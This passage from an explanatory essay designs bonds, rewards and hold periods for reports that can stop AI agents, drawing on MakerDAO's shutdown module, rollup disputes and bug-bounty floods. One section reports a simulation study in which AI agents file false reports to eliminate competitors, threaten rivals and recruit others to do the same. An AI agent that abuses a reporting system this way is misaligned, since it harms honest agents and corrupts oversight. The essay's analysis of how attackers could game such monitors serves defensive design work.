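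Soon afterwards, a community member who posts as AstronautThis calculated whether such a bet would be profitable. The attacker in *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* borrows and sells MKR, burns other MKR to shut the system down, and then buys back the borrowed amount at the lower price. The analysis assumes that MKR costs $1,500 before the attack and $75 at its lowest point, and that the attacker can borrow 110,000 MKR. The bet then earns 110,000 × ($1,500 − $75) = $156.75 million, but burning 150,000 MKR costs $225 million, so the attacker loses $68.25 million.

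The same inputs give the result for other thresholds:

| Threshold (MKR) | Cost of burning | Attacker's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 (first proposal) | $75 million | $81.75 million profit |
| 100,000 (until May 2022) | $150 million | $6.75 million profit |
| 104,500 | $156.75 million | break-even |
| 150,000 | $225 million | $68.25 million loss |

The upper two rows use mid-2022 figures for the prices and the amount available to borrow, so they don't show that anyone missed a real opportunity. But the break-even point doesn't depend on the starting price, because the attacker pays the same price for the tokens to burn as for the tokens in the bet. Break-even is therefore the number of tokens available to borrow times the percentage fall, here 110,000 × 95%. AstronautThis recommends a threshold well above the number of tokens anyone can borrow, which is safe even if the price falls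 to zero.

In the calculation, the attacker can buy 150,000 MKR without driving up the price. A real attack would have cost more, because the market was so thin that selling just 10,000 MKR could have halved the price. Burning over 15% of all MKR might also have supported the price of the rest and spoiled the attacker's bet against it. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out bets against other cryptocurrencies, which could have increased the gain.

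The module took the bond every time, so s in the deterrence condition was 1 and the bond only had to exceed the gain. The incentives were much worse for an honest holder. Someone with 1,000 MKR who learned of a critical bug could burn $1.5 million worth of tokens for everyone's benefit, or sell them before the news spread. AstronautThis concluded that selling would probably be more profitable, and that practice drills would not reveal the problem because nobody in a drill faces that choice. It was also unclear which emergencies justified a shutdown. For these two reasons, the analysis suggested that the community consider disabling the module. *Forum at a Glance* (nothsa, alec and artem_gordon, 2022) reports that the community was polled informally on the idea that summer, for the same reasons.

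*A new defence against governance attacks* proposes a milder bond. In its example, holders who suspect an attack lock up 50,000 MKR for a month instead of burning it, and anyone can then block pending governance decisions for a week. If the alarm was an honest mistake, the other holders can vote to return the tokens early. If they think the depositors were only stalling, the tokens stay locked for the full month. The lock does little harm to an honest holder, but it might not deter a malicious one. Even according to the proposal, a malicious minority could use the mechanism to delay an urgent repair.

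MakerDAO, by then operating as Sky, disabled the module in 2025 while replacing MKR with a new token, SKY. Its *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025) set the required amount of MKR to infinity. According to MakerDAO's *Legacy Executive Proposals*, the vote passed on 16 May and took effect on 19 May. The proposal lists the step as part of the token change and gives no separate safety reason, so it is unclear whether the objections of 2022 played a part. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Chief Migration Smart Contracts* (2025), an audit of the change, excluded the economic consequences of disabling the module from its scope.

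Sky kept some emergency powers. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the DSS Emergency Spells Smart Contracts* (2025) describes ready-made measures that each halt one function, such as new borrowing against one kind of collateral. Token holders can activate them by vote without the usual delay. These measures do less damage than a full shutdown, but they rely on an honest majority, so they don't replace the module's protection against a malicious majority.

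A shutdown procedure for AI agents could avoid the worst feature of MakerDAO's shutdown module by returning the bond whenever a ratifier upholds the report. MakerDAO had no independent ratifier to judge reports, and if a majority of voters had been malicious, the attackers themselves would have voted on refunds.

### Attackers who accept a loss

Both bond conditions assume the attacker wants to make money. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* cites experiments in which people harmed others without any financial incentive, and expects some blockchain users to accept small losses for social or ideological reasons. It assigns each person a minimum griefing factor at which they would attack. A person whose minimum is 2 would give up $300 to cost the firm $1,200, but would not give up $3,333 for the same damage. Someone with a strong enough grudge might pay either amount.

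For such people, the bond limits how often they can attack. With $100,000 to spend and a bond of $300, an attacker could pay for 333 six-hour holds. Placed back to back, these holds would shut the agent down for 83 days, and the firm would lose about $400,000. With a bond of $3,333, the same budget would pay for only 30 holds, or seven and a half days, and the firm would lose $36,000. Giving forfeited bonds to the firm would reduce its losses further. Researchers have considered a similar use of collateral for the Lightning Network.

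A government could afford any bond that a small supplier could pay. AstronautThis saw no clear way to protect MakerDAO against state-backed attackers and thought that disabling the module might be prudent if such attackers were a concern. For an AI agent, capping the total time that unconfirmed reports can keep it on hold would work against rich and poor attackers alike.

### Floods of careless reports

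Other people mean no harm but file bad reports because they hope for a reward and haven't checked their claims. AI systems now let them produce such reports in bulk. Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws without requiring a bond have already had this problem.

One of them is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026, and 20 since the start of the year. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards to remove the "incentive for people to submit crap". According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project planned to take reports through GitHub from February, without paying for them.

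GitHub did not suit the project, which went back to HackerOne in March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published that April, Stenberg writes that worthless AI reports are no longer a problem. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, when it had already received more than twice as many as in earlier years. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, but most were very good. About 15 to 16% identified a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, and a growing share of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects described the same trend in an informal poll.

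Ending the rewards may have driven away the careless reporters. But AI tools were improving at the same time, and many other projects saw the same trend, which suggests that better tools account for much of the change. The project's recovery is therefore weak evidence about incentives. It does show that a reporting channel can recover from a flood of bad reports without a bond, and that good reports can overload the people who read them. Stenberg expected the growing volume to increase the strain on maintainers.

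A small bond would deter mass-produced guesses. Suppose a reward is $500, each guess has a 1% chance of success, and writing one costs almost nothing. Without a bond, each guess earns $5 on average, so it pays to send thousands. With a $10 bond, each guess loses about $4.90 on average. A careful witness with an 80% chance of success would lose only $2 of that bond on average. Deterring guesswork takes a far smaller bond than deterring the rival who wants the shipment.

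A large bond could keep out many useful reporters. A reporter with a 16% chance of success, in line with curl's average, would need a reward of $18,750 to justify a bond of $3,333 and $200 of costs. Careful reporters have better odds, but they can't always prove this in advance. A project like curl loses only the time it takes to read an unbonded report. If such a report could also trigger a six-hour hold, 100 reports with a 16% success rate would cost operators about $100,000 in false stops. A designer could accept reports for free and require a bond only from witnesses who want the agent stopped before anyone has examined the evidence.

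### Witnesses who cannot afford the bond

Even if a bond is a fair bet, some witnesses can't afford to post it. A supplier with $1,000 in the bank can't post a $3,333 bond, however strong its evidence.

The twenty suppliers in the example could pool their money, at $167 each, but they would have to agree on how to share any reward. MakerDAO's documentation warns that a holder who publicly deposited too few tokens, hoping others would join, would probably lose them, because the people in charge would see the deposits and disable the shutdown module first. Even honest people in charge might disable it to keep out trolls. MakerDAO advised holders to coordinate beforehand, ideally through a program that hid who had pledged and how much. Suppliers would need similar secrecy, since an operator who saw a half-filled pool would have time to delete logs. They would also need to act quickly, because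 two hours of collecting pledges would add $10,000 to their losses, three times the bond.

A trade association or an insurer could act as a sponsor and post the bond in return for the reward. If it backed 100 reports, each with an 80% chance of success, it could expect to lose 20 bonds, about $67,000, and spend $20,000 on evidence. Eighty rewards of $1,083 would cover both. A single supplier can't spread the risk like this. Sponsors would also have a reason to reject weak reports before they reached the ratifier, but they might turn away a witness with a 30% chance of success even when the suspected violation was serious. The procedure would have to require sponsors to identify themselves, or the rival could secretly pay a needy supplier's bond.

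Designers could also waive the bond for people the agent has directly harmed. The supplier could prove a direct connection with an order number, but so could the rival, after selling the agent a few boxes through a front company. Reducing the bond by the documented loss would be safer. A supplier who had lost $1,500 would then post $1,833, and an attacker who wanted a full waiver would first have to lose $3,333 to the agent. The reduction would not help people whose harm is hard to price, such as someone whose private emails an agent has disclosed.

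The bond could instead start low and double after every rejected report. If the first bond were $300, the 80% witness would need a reward of only $325. An attacker with $100,000 could afford eight rejected reports, because the ninth would require a bond of $76,800, whereas a fixed $300 bond would allow 333. The low first bond would not deter the rival who needs only one hold to earn $3,000. Attackers could also avoid the increases by opening a new account for each report, so witnesses would have to prove their identity, which might frighten off an employee reporting on an employer's agent.

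Tying the increase to the accused agent instead would avoid the identity check but let a guilty operator price out honest witnesses. Four weak reports from the operator's friends would cost $4,500 in forfeited bonds, and the next witness would have to post $4,800. If the operator saves $200 for each hour the agent runs, it would recover the $4,500 by keeping the agent running for another 23 hours.

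## Paying honest witnesses without paying the accused's friends

The supplier in the example had already noticed the cancelled orders, so a reward only had to cover the cost of evidence and the risk of losing the bond. Someone who monitors agents for a living also needs to be paid for the days when there is nothing to report.

### Why watchers stop watching

A professional watcher might spend $50 checking one day of the purchasing agent's orders and earn $1,000 for a confirmed violation. If the agent breaks the rules on one day in ten, a check earns $100 on average and the watcher makes a profit. If the threat of reports then reduces violations to one day in a hundred, a check earns an average of $10, less than its $50 cost. The watcher stops checking and violations become profitable again, a problem researchers call the verifier's dilemma.

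The firm may settle on violating the rules on only some days, and the watcher on checking on only some days. The watcher breaks even if violations occur on 5% of days (50 / 1,000). If the firm gains $2,000 from an undetected violation and loses $8,000 from a detected one, it breaks even when the watcher checks on 20% of days, because 0.8 × 2,000 = 0.2 × 8,000. At these rates, the watcher misses 80% of violations.

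Raising the firm's loss to $18,000 would not reduce violations. The watcher would check on only 10% of days, and the violation rate would stay at 5% because it depends on the watcher's cost and reward. Doubling the reward would halve the rate.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the same problem for rollups. In its numerical example, the party that posts results and the party that can check them (the checker) put up the same stake, a check costs 1/24 of that stake, and an undetected fraud earns 24 times the stake. A successful challenger gets half of the fraudster's stake. Landis arrives at a fraud rate of about 30%, but this can't be stable, because the checker would then do best to check every time. The same figures give a stable outcome in which fraud occurs in one case out of 12 and the checker misses one in 25 of those frauds. That is one successful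 fraud in 300 cases, so Landis's conclusion that the incentives fail still holds.

According to Landis, the dilemma had not caused practical trouble as of 2023 because existing rollups still relied on a central party to post results. Some people also run checking software for reasons other than the reward. Frequent traders, for example, want the data and assurance that their own transactions are safe. Suppliers likewise watch a purchasing agent for free while they do business with it, but each sees only its own orders.

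No payment system can make both the accused and the watcher behave honestly all the time if checking costs money and a report contains only "pass" or "fail". *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves this for systems that check the training of AI models. If the accused never cheats, "pass" is always the right answer, and a watcher can report it without checking. To be paid, watchers would have to report something they could learn only by checking.

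### When the accused reports itself

Suppose the wholesale firm must deposit $100,000 before its agent can trade, and the first witness to report a violation receives the whole deposit once the violation is confirmed. If the firm expects a report, it can have a friend report the violation first, collect the $100,000 and give it back. This is called self-challenge. The agent still stops, but the firm keeps its money, and the supplier gets nothing for its evidence and may not bother to report next time.

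Lee (2025) analyses this trick for rollups in *Hollow Victory*. If the winner of a challenge receives a fraction a of the loser's deposit D, a fraudster who challenges itself loses only (1 − a)D. Most rollups pay the winner all or nearly all of the deposit, so the fraudster loses almost nothing. Arbitrum, one of the largest, guarantees the winner only 1%, although its governing body can award more. In the example, the firm would still lose $99,000 with a 1% reward. But the supplier would earn only $1,000, slightly less than the $1,083 it needed to risk a $3,333 bond.

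An accused party without friends can sell the winning place instead. Several disputes about the same rollup result can run side by side, and the accused can influence which one it loses first. Lee describes an auction in which the highest bidder gets that place and pays the accused the second-highest bid. Anyone who doesn't bid gets nothing, so the bids approach the full reward. If the n bidders' valuations are spread evenly over a range of width μ, just below the full reward, the accused can expect to lose

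(1 − a)D + 2μ/(n + 1)

When the winner receives the whole deposit and μ is $1,000, the accused loses $500 with three bidders and $200 with nine. A larger reward and more competition among witnesses therefore both help the accused.

Lee probably overestimates how many witnesses would bid. The condition for joining compares the cost of taking part with the winner's gain and ignores the losers, who also pay. If taking part costs $10, that condition allows up to 98 bidders, but counting the losers allows only nine. Nine bidders are still enough to cut a $100,000 penalty to $200.

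### One winner

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any reward can achieve two goals at once. Honest witnesses must not lose money on average, and the accused and its accomplices must together lose a minimum share of the deposit. The model has six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | the accused's deposit | $100,000 |
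| a | share of the deposit paid to witnesses; the system destroys the rest | to be chosen |
| N | number of witnesses | 20 or 200 |
| c | highest cost per witness | $500 |
| f | share of witnesses who work with the accused, always below half | 0.4 |
| e | share of the deposit that the accused's side must lose | 0.7 |

If only one witness can win the reward, the result depends on who controls the order of the reports. When the accused sells first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone because the payment stays within their group. Honest witnesses then never win, and they lose what they spent finding the violation.

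An independent auctioneer doesn't solve the problem. On many blockchains, whoever assembles the next block can sell priority to the highest bidder. Witnesses have already paid for their evidence by then, so it makes sense for them to bid almost the whole reward, which leaves the winner too little to recover the cost of the evidence. This assumes strong competition, and a witness without serious rivals might still profit. In a shutdown procedure, whoever runs the inbox for reports could sell priority in the same way.

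A random draw among the valid reports removes the auction, but gives each of N witnesses only a 1/N chance of winning. Suppose $300 of the $500 pays for finding the violation and $200 for pursuing the case, which only the winner has to do. The reward must then be at least N × $300 + $200, or $6,200 for 20 witnesses and $60,200 for 200.

### Sharing the reward

If all valid reports share the reward equally, each witness receives aD/N. This covers the cost c if a is at least Nc/D. Accomplices recover faD for the accused, whose side therefore loses (1 − fa)D. That loss is at least eD if a is no more than (1 − e)/f. Since nobody can pay out more than the whole deposit, the full condition is

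Nc/D ≤ a ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − e)/f

In the example, the upper limit is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. With 20 witnesses, the lower limit is 0.10, so any share from 0.10 to 0.75 works. At a = 0.75, each witness receives $3,750, the eight accomplices return $30,000 to the firm, and the firm's side loses the required $70,000. With 150 witnesses, only a = 0.75 works. With 200, the lower limit rises to 1, which is above the upper limit, so no share works.

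Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe sharing as a way to add honest witnesses without raising the deposit. They show that a deposit of cA/(1 − e) is enough, where A is the number of accomplices, provided that accomplices make up more than 1 − e of all witnesses, here 30%. For eight accomplices the deposit is $13,333, which is enough for up to 26 witnesses. Beyond that, the deposit has to cover every witness's costs, at $500 each, so it grows with the number of witnesses again. If accomplices remain 40% of a growing crowd, the formula still applies, but the deposit rises with the number of accomplices. With 200 witnesses, 80 of them accomplices, it reaches $133,333.

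A fair draw can handle more witnesses than sharing can. For 200 witnesses, a draw needs $60,200, which is within the $75,000 maximum, while sharing needs $100,000 because every witness pays to pursue the case. The advantage of sharing is that nobody gains much by controlling the order of reports.

The assumption that accomplices make up less than half of the witnesses is harder to defend. Equal sharing pays every account the same amount, and a firm can open as many accounts as it likes. If it adds 80 accounts to the original 20 witnesses, it and its accomplices control 88 of the 100 accounts. At a = 0.75, it gets $66,000 back and loses $34,000. The extra accounts cost little because they can all submit the same evidence, and they get their bonds back because the report is true.

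One defence is to shrink the total reward as reports multiply. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, propose this for Truebit, a system that pays strangers to carry out and check computations. If J is the reward for a single reporter, k reporters together receive no more than J/2^(k−1). A $75,000 reward falls to $37,500 in total for two reporters and about $4,700 for five, so opening a second account loses money. But someone who wants to drive witnesses away can file a hundred reports and reduce the reward to almost nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner recognise this attack, but they expect watchers to keep choosing tasks at random, so the attacker can't tell which tasks will go unchecked.

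### Burning part of the deposit and sealing reports

Burning, or permanently destroying, part of the deposit ensures that the firm loses at least that amount, however many accounts it controls. If a quarter of the $100,000 is burned, a firm that challenges itself through another account loses at least $25,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner cap reporters' rewards at half of a wrongdoer's deposit for the same reason. Giving the burned share to victims instead would do more good, but the firm's friends could pose as victims too.

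Lee suggests two further changes. One is to lock up the reward until the reporting period ends, so that the accused gains nothing by choosing which dispute to lose first. A friend could still see an early report and copy it. The other is to prevent copying by having witnesses submit a hash of their decision first and reveal the decision later. This takes extra transactions, and even a sealed submission may signal that someone has found a violation. Witnesses could hide the real reports by also making regular sealed submissions when they have nothing to report.

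Burning works even when an accomplice reports first, but sealing can't stop an accomplice who is well prepared. Unless its agent acted on its own, the firm knows about its violation before anyone else and can have a complete report ready in advance. Lee and colleagues raise this concern about newer rollups in which a single cryptographic proof settles the dispute, because a fraudster can start computing the proof before committing the fraud.

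### How Ethereum pays for reports

Ethereum pays very little for evidence of double-signing, and the person who found it gets nothing. *Electra*, the specification for one of Ethereum's upgrades, sets the reward at 1/4,096 of the offender's stake, or about 0.0078 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for a stake of 32 ETH. At that rate, rewards for all 573 slashings in Rated's count would have totalled about 4.5 ETH if each validator had staked 32 ETH.

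The reward goes to the validator who includes the evidence in a block. Edgington explains that it exists to make including the evidence worth the effort. The code allows a separate payment to the finder, but the network doesn't use it. According to eth2book's *Part 3*, an annotated copy of the rules, one reason is that reports are "too easy to steal", since a block's producer could present someone else's discovery as its own.

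An offender can also report itself. Since Electra, the immediate penalty has been exactly as large as the reward, so an offender that happens to produce the block with the evidence recovers the whole immediate penalty. (Before Electra, that penalty was 1 ETH on a stake of 32 ETH.) Self-reporting still doesn't help much, because the offender has to leave, loses money while waiting to withdraw its stake, and may face the larger second penalty. Ethereum's reward for reporting is tiny, and reporters get no share of the second penalty, so an offender's friends can't return it.

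Such a small reward is probably enough because other validators receive the contradictory messages in the course of their normal work, so finding the evidence takes very little extra effort. Ethereum's reward would be too small for the supplier, who spends $200 on evidence and may still lose the case.

### Paid watchers and planted violations

The verifier's dilemma arises because watchers decide for themselves each day whether to check. A marketplace could instead hire an auditor and bind it to check on random days. With the earlier figures, checking slightly more than 20% of days would make violations unprofitable, at a cost of about $10 a day. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) uses the same principle in a market for AI computing, where cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain.

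Random checks save little when a violation is very profitable. If a fraud is worth 24 times the stake, Landis's formula requires checking more than 96% of cases. The marketplace also needs a way to confirm that the auditor did each check, because paying for every "no violation" report would reward auditors who didn't look.

One response is to compare several watchers' answers. In an example from *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking AI models' output, watchers gain 6 units for agreeing with the accepted group of results and lose 2 for disagreeing. This suits computations, where the honest answer is a number that is hard to guess, but it would suit verdicts on an agent's conduct less well. If violations occur on 1% of days, a watcher who always answers "no violation" would earn 5.92 units a day on average without looking (0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 2).

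Planted violations give watchers something to find even if everyone behaves. In Truebit, whoever performs a computation submits a correct and an incorrect answer, both sealed. A random draw then decides which one to present, and about one time in a thousand it is the incorrect one. Watchers can't predict when this will happen, so they have to check every computation to win the jackpot for catching a planted error. If a check costs $50, the jackpot has to be at least $50,000 to cover a thousand checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a surcharge of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation.

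*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* uses harmless markers instead of errors. The person training a model runs some stages with a different but permitted sequence of random numbers, and watchers earn money for each such stage they identify. There are two kinds of marker, so a watcher who guesses between them is wrong half the time and loses money on average, because a wrong guess costs more than a right one earns. Five watchers examine the same stages, and a majority decides. If one of them works with the accused, the chance of catching a dishonest stage falls from 1/2 to 5/16, and if two do, it falls to 1/8. Watchers can make up for this by checking 60% more stages in the first case and 300% more in the second.

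A marketplace could run decoy agents that cancel orders from decoy suppliers. With one planted violation every 20 days and a $1,000 reward, a watcher would cover its $50 daily cost even if no real agent ever broke a rule. The marketplace would have to pay that $50 a day from its fees. Landis also warns that watchers may work out who plants the errors and check only them. The decoys would therefore have to look like ordinary firms, and anyone who knew the schedule of planted violations could sell it. Planted violations would also not help the real supplier, who sees only its own orders and would never come across a decoy.

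### AI agents as witnesses

AI agents could make watching much cheaper. If a check by an AI agent costs $5 instead of $500, 200 witnesses can share as little as 1% of the $100,000 deposit without losing money. But agents can have reasons to lie about one another.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings. Agents competed to write popular advertisements, give the better chatbot answers, or catch fish in a shared lake, and they could report one another for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were bad. Some of these ran on models that the researchers had trained on insecure code or harmful advice unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at all costs, some with hints or explicit orders to misuse the reports. At first, a single report removed the accused permanently, with no check, bond or reward, so an agent could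 gain from a false report only by removing a competitor.

In the advertising and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones, although nobody had taught them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few threatened rivals or tried to recruit other agents to file reports. In the fishing setting, the badly trained agents reported mostly real violations, probably because stopping others from overfishing left more fish for themselves. But when agents in that setting were merely told to win aggressively, they filed so many false reports that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

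Ye and Steinhardt then compared this rule with four others across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The scores show how well each rule removed violators while sparing the rest, with 1 being no better than chance:

| Rule | Worst score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every report removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small AI model checks each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Same check, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
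| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters after a rejected report resembles an extremely high bond. It worked best against agents told to flood the system with lies, but it also removed good agents that had made a mistake or whose reports the checker had wrongly rejected. The growing penalties never produced the highest peak, but they ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

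Under that rule, each agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. After v confirmed and w rejected reports, its reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × w(w + 1)/2)

where k sets the severity. With k = 3, one false report lowers it to 0.33 and a second to 0.17. The agent would need six confirmed reports to make up for one false report, and 18 to make up for two. An agent can't keep its standing by mixing lies with true reports, because each new lie costs more than the last. The checker looks at a case only when the combined reliability of those who reported it reaches 2/3, so it can ignore a known liar who reports alone.

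These are simulations of 15 rounds, in which another AI model decided what counted as a violation. That model agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents. The scores measure which agents the rules removed, not whether the threat of a report made the others behave better. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test attacks on the checker itself.

A reliability record has the same weaknesses as a bond that doubles after each rejected report. The simulations had a fixed set of agents, but on an open marketplace a liar could reset its reliability to 2/3 by opening a new account. The rival who wants the scarce shipment also needs only one report, because a new agent's first report is enough to start a check. If the executor stops the accused agent before the check is complete, the rival gets its six hours.

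## What a report stops, and for how long

The earlier calculations were based on an assumed six-hour hold, which costs the wholesale firm $1,200 if the report is false. A false hold of seven days, roughly the time large optimistic rollups allow for disputing a result, would cost $33,600. The $3,333 bond that was enough to deter the rival would then cover only a tenth of the firm's loss.

A shutdown procedure has three separate time periods, so copying a rollup's seven days would be a mistake. The reporting period is how long a witness has to complain about an event, the hold is how long the agent stays stopped, and the decision time is how long the ratifier takes. For example, a supplier could have 30 days to report a cancelled order, while the agent stops for six hours and the ratifier takes a week. On a rollup, the reporting period and the hold run at the same time, because every result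 waits from the moment someone posts it, whether or not anyone objects.

### Why rollups wait about a week

According to L2BEAT, a website that monitors and rates rollups, the biggest misconception about challenge periods is that they reflect the time needed to play out a dispute. A commenter on L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* wrote that a dispute in one widely used system takes about 70 steps. One step needs up to three hours of computing and the others usually take less than five minutes each, so the whole dispute needs less than nine hours.

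The rest of the week protects against censorship, since anyone with more than half of Ethereum's stake can keep challengers' messages off the main chain. On a rollup, a false result becomes final if no objection arrives in time, so censorship can let a thief take users' deposits. Ordinary Ethereum accounts don't have this risk, because moving their money takes the owner's signature. The only way to end the censorship is a hard fork, in which the community switches to a version of Ethereum without the censoring validators. L2BEAT allows one day to notice the censorship, five days to agree on the fork, build it and activate it, and one day for the dispute itself.

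Nobody has tested these estimates. Another commenter found seven days somewhat arbitrary, since Ethereum's best-known fork, after the theft from an investment fund called The DAO, took nearly a month. L2BEAT also describes a less conspicuous attack. If the honest side has to make 35 moves and the attacker delays each by about five hours, the seven days run out even though no message was blocked for as long as a day.

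L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the website's minimum to five days for rollups in which a security council can still change the code immediately. Users of those rollups already have to trust the council, so L2BEAT no longer requires protection against a hostile majority of validators. One of the five days guards against attackers who bribe block producers, and the other four allow for network failures. Four days is eight times the 12 hours that Buterin had suggested as an upper limit based on Ethereum's worst incidents. The minimum is still seven days for rollups without a council that has this power.

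Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup, had accidentally fallen below the old minimum. Its one-week challenge period was calculated for a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds, so when blocks began to arrive every 12 seconds, the period shrank to six days and eight hours.

### What it costs to keep a complaint out

Censoring through bribery costs less than buying half of Ethereum's stake. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much money an honest challenger needs to withstand the bribery. Three of the paper's four authors work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.

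In their model, a defender has to get N messages into a sequence of T blocks. For each block, the defender offers the producer a fee for including the next message. The attacker sees the offer and can pay the producer the same amount to leave the message out. Only the side that wins the block pays. A defender with a budget of D can offer D/N every time. To stop the defender, the attacker must win all but N − 1 of the blocks, at a price of D/N each. The attacker can therefore be sure of winning only with a budget A of at least

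A = D × (T − N + 1) / N

An attacker with that much money can let the defender win every block for which the defender offers more than D/N, because the defender will run out of money before winning N such blocks.

A week has about 50,000 blocks, and a dispute on Arbitrum takes up to 60 messages from the honest side, so the attacker has to spend 832 times the defender's budget. An attacker who could steal everything deposited on Arbitrum, about $10 billion at the time, might be willing to spend that much on bribes, and a defender would need $12 million to be safe. About 2% of block producers use standard software that picks the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a message out of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the whole block at a higher fee, which costs about 60 times as much, so the defender needs only $5.6 million. If about 20 producers could each add the message to a block,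 less than $1 million would be enough.

A shorter period helps the attacker. With one day, or 7,200 blocks, the defender would need $84 million against the same $10 billion. L2BEAT allowed one day for this kind of attack because a fee of about $14 million would get a transaction through against $100 billion in bribes. The formula gives the same figure for a single message but $840 million for 60 messages in one day, so the allowance suits disputes that need only a few moves much better than long ones.

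Berger and colleagues assume that block producers care only about the current block. They leave out Ethereum's base fee, which everyone pays and which rises quickly when blocks are full. They also leave to future work the case where attackers start several disputes at once.

A similar calculation applies to any inbox for reports about AI agents. The supplier has to get only one report through, so N is 1. If a corrupt clerk runs the inbox and the wholesale firm has to bribe the clerk again every hour, the firm must pay six times what the supplier would pay for delivery when the reporting period is six hours, and 720 times as much when it is 30 days. A long reporting period is also much less of a burden here than on a rollup, because the agent keeps working until someone complains. But the firm would have to keep its logs for 30 days, and some of the evidence would be weeks old.

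### One dispute after another

Someone who wants only to delay a result can challenge it repeatedly. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* describes this as a delay attack, in which the attacker opens many disputes that the system has to settle one by one. The attacker loses every dispute, but the correct result stays unconfirmed for as long as the attacker can pay.

Arbitrum introduced a dispute protocol called BoLD in February 2025 to put a limit on this. BoLD disputes are between claims about the state of the rollup, not between people. Only one claim can be right, and anyone can compute which one it is, so a single set of moves defends it against all its rivals at once. Each side has its own clock, as in chess, which runs only while that side has to move, so an attacker who stalls uses up its own time.

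According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, an unchallenged claim becomes final after about 6.4 days. A challenge adds at most another 6.4 days, even if it arrives just before the deadline, and Arbitrum's *bold faq* explains that further challenges do not lengthen the delay. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, adds a two-day grace period, which brings the maximum to about 15 days.

Posting a claim requires a one-time bond of 3,600 ETH. Fighting a dispute to the end requires two more bonds, of 555 and 79 ETH. *AIP* lowered these two from an earlier plan of 1,110 ETH in total. An attacker who posts a second false claim risks another 3,600 ETH and gains no extra time. Honest challengers need the same sums, but they can pool their money and get it back if they win.

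A marketplace for AI agents could adopt the same principle by adding each new report about the same orders to the open case. Without this rule, a rival who filed ten reports in a row could keep the purchasing agent on hold for 60 hours and cost the firm $12,000. If the reports were joined and could extend the hold only once, the firm would lose at most $2,400.

However, reports about an agent don't all concern one question with one right answer. After a rejected report about cancelled orders, the rival can allege late payment, and then a data leak. A limit on the total time that unconfirmed reports can stop an agent, for example 12 hours a month, would cover these new allegations too. But the guilty operator could have friends use up the 12 hours with two weak reports. The operator would lose $2,400 in work and $6,667 in bonds, which together is less than the suppliers lose in two hours.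 So once an agent has reached its limit, the marketplace should still accept reports but have a ratifier examine them before stopping the agent again.

Better proof can also shorten the wait. Base, a rollup started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, now checks results with proofs from secure hardware and with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that this system went live in May 2026. A result with one kind of proof waits seven days, but if both kinds agree, withdrawals can be final in as little as one day, according to Base. In August 2026, Arbitrum announced that it had extended BoLD to accept zero-knowledge proofs, which could cut the wait to hours. The extension was not yet in use on Arbitrum One and still needed a vote.

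For AI agents, the time needed to decide a report could likewise depend on the evidence. A program can check in seconds whether an agent exceeded a limit on late cancellations, but people could take days to decide a claim about why it cancelled.

### Actions that cannot wait

A rollup's users can keep trading during the challenge period, and only withdrawals to the main chain have to wait. An agent's email arrives within seconds, and its payments may be impossible to recall. Delaying everything the purchasing agent does by six hours in case someone objects would make it nearly useless. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of action, whether a complaint can stop it and at what point.

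*Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes a format for recording that decision. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The draft is one independent researcher's proposal, not a standard, and expires in March 2027.

Pinto's example is Alice, whose account an AI agent suspends on behalf of a platform. The agent may have had valid permission, but this does not tell Alice where to complain, how long she has, or whether a complaint changes anything. Under the proposal, every permission would come with a signed statement of these terms, and nobody could change them after the event. The statement would give a complaint one of three effects:

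- **None.** The agent's action goes ahead.
- **Hold before execution.** The action waits if the complaint arrives before the agent has carried it out.
- **Fence after execution.** The action has already happened, but its result does not become final for now.

A fence would suit the cancelled orders. Suppose the marketplace normally returns the firm's payment a day after a cancellation. A complaint from the supplier would hold the money until the ratifier decides. The firm would go without the money for a few days, but the agent could keep working. The truck would still have made a wasted trip, and Pinto stresses that a fence neither undoes an action nor compensates anyone.

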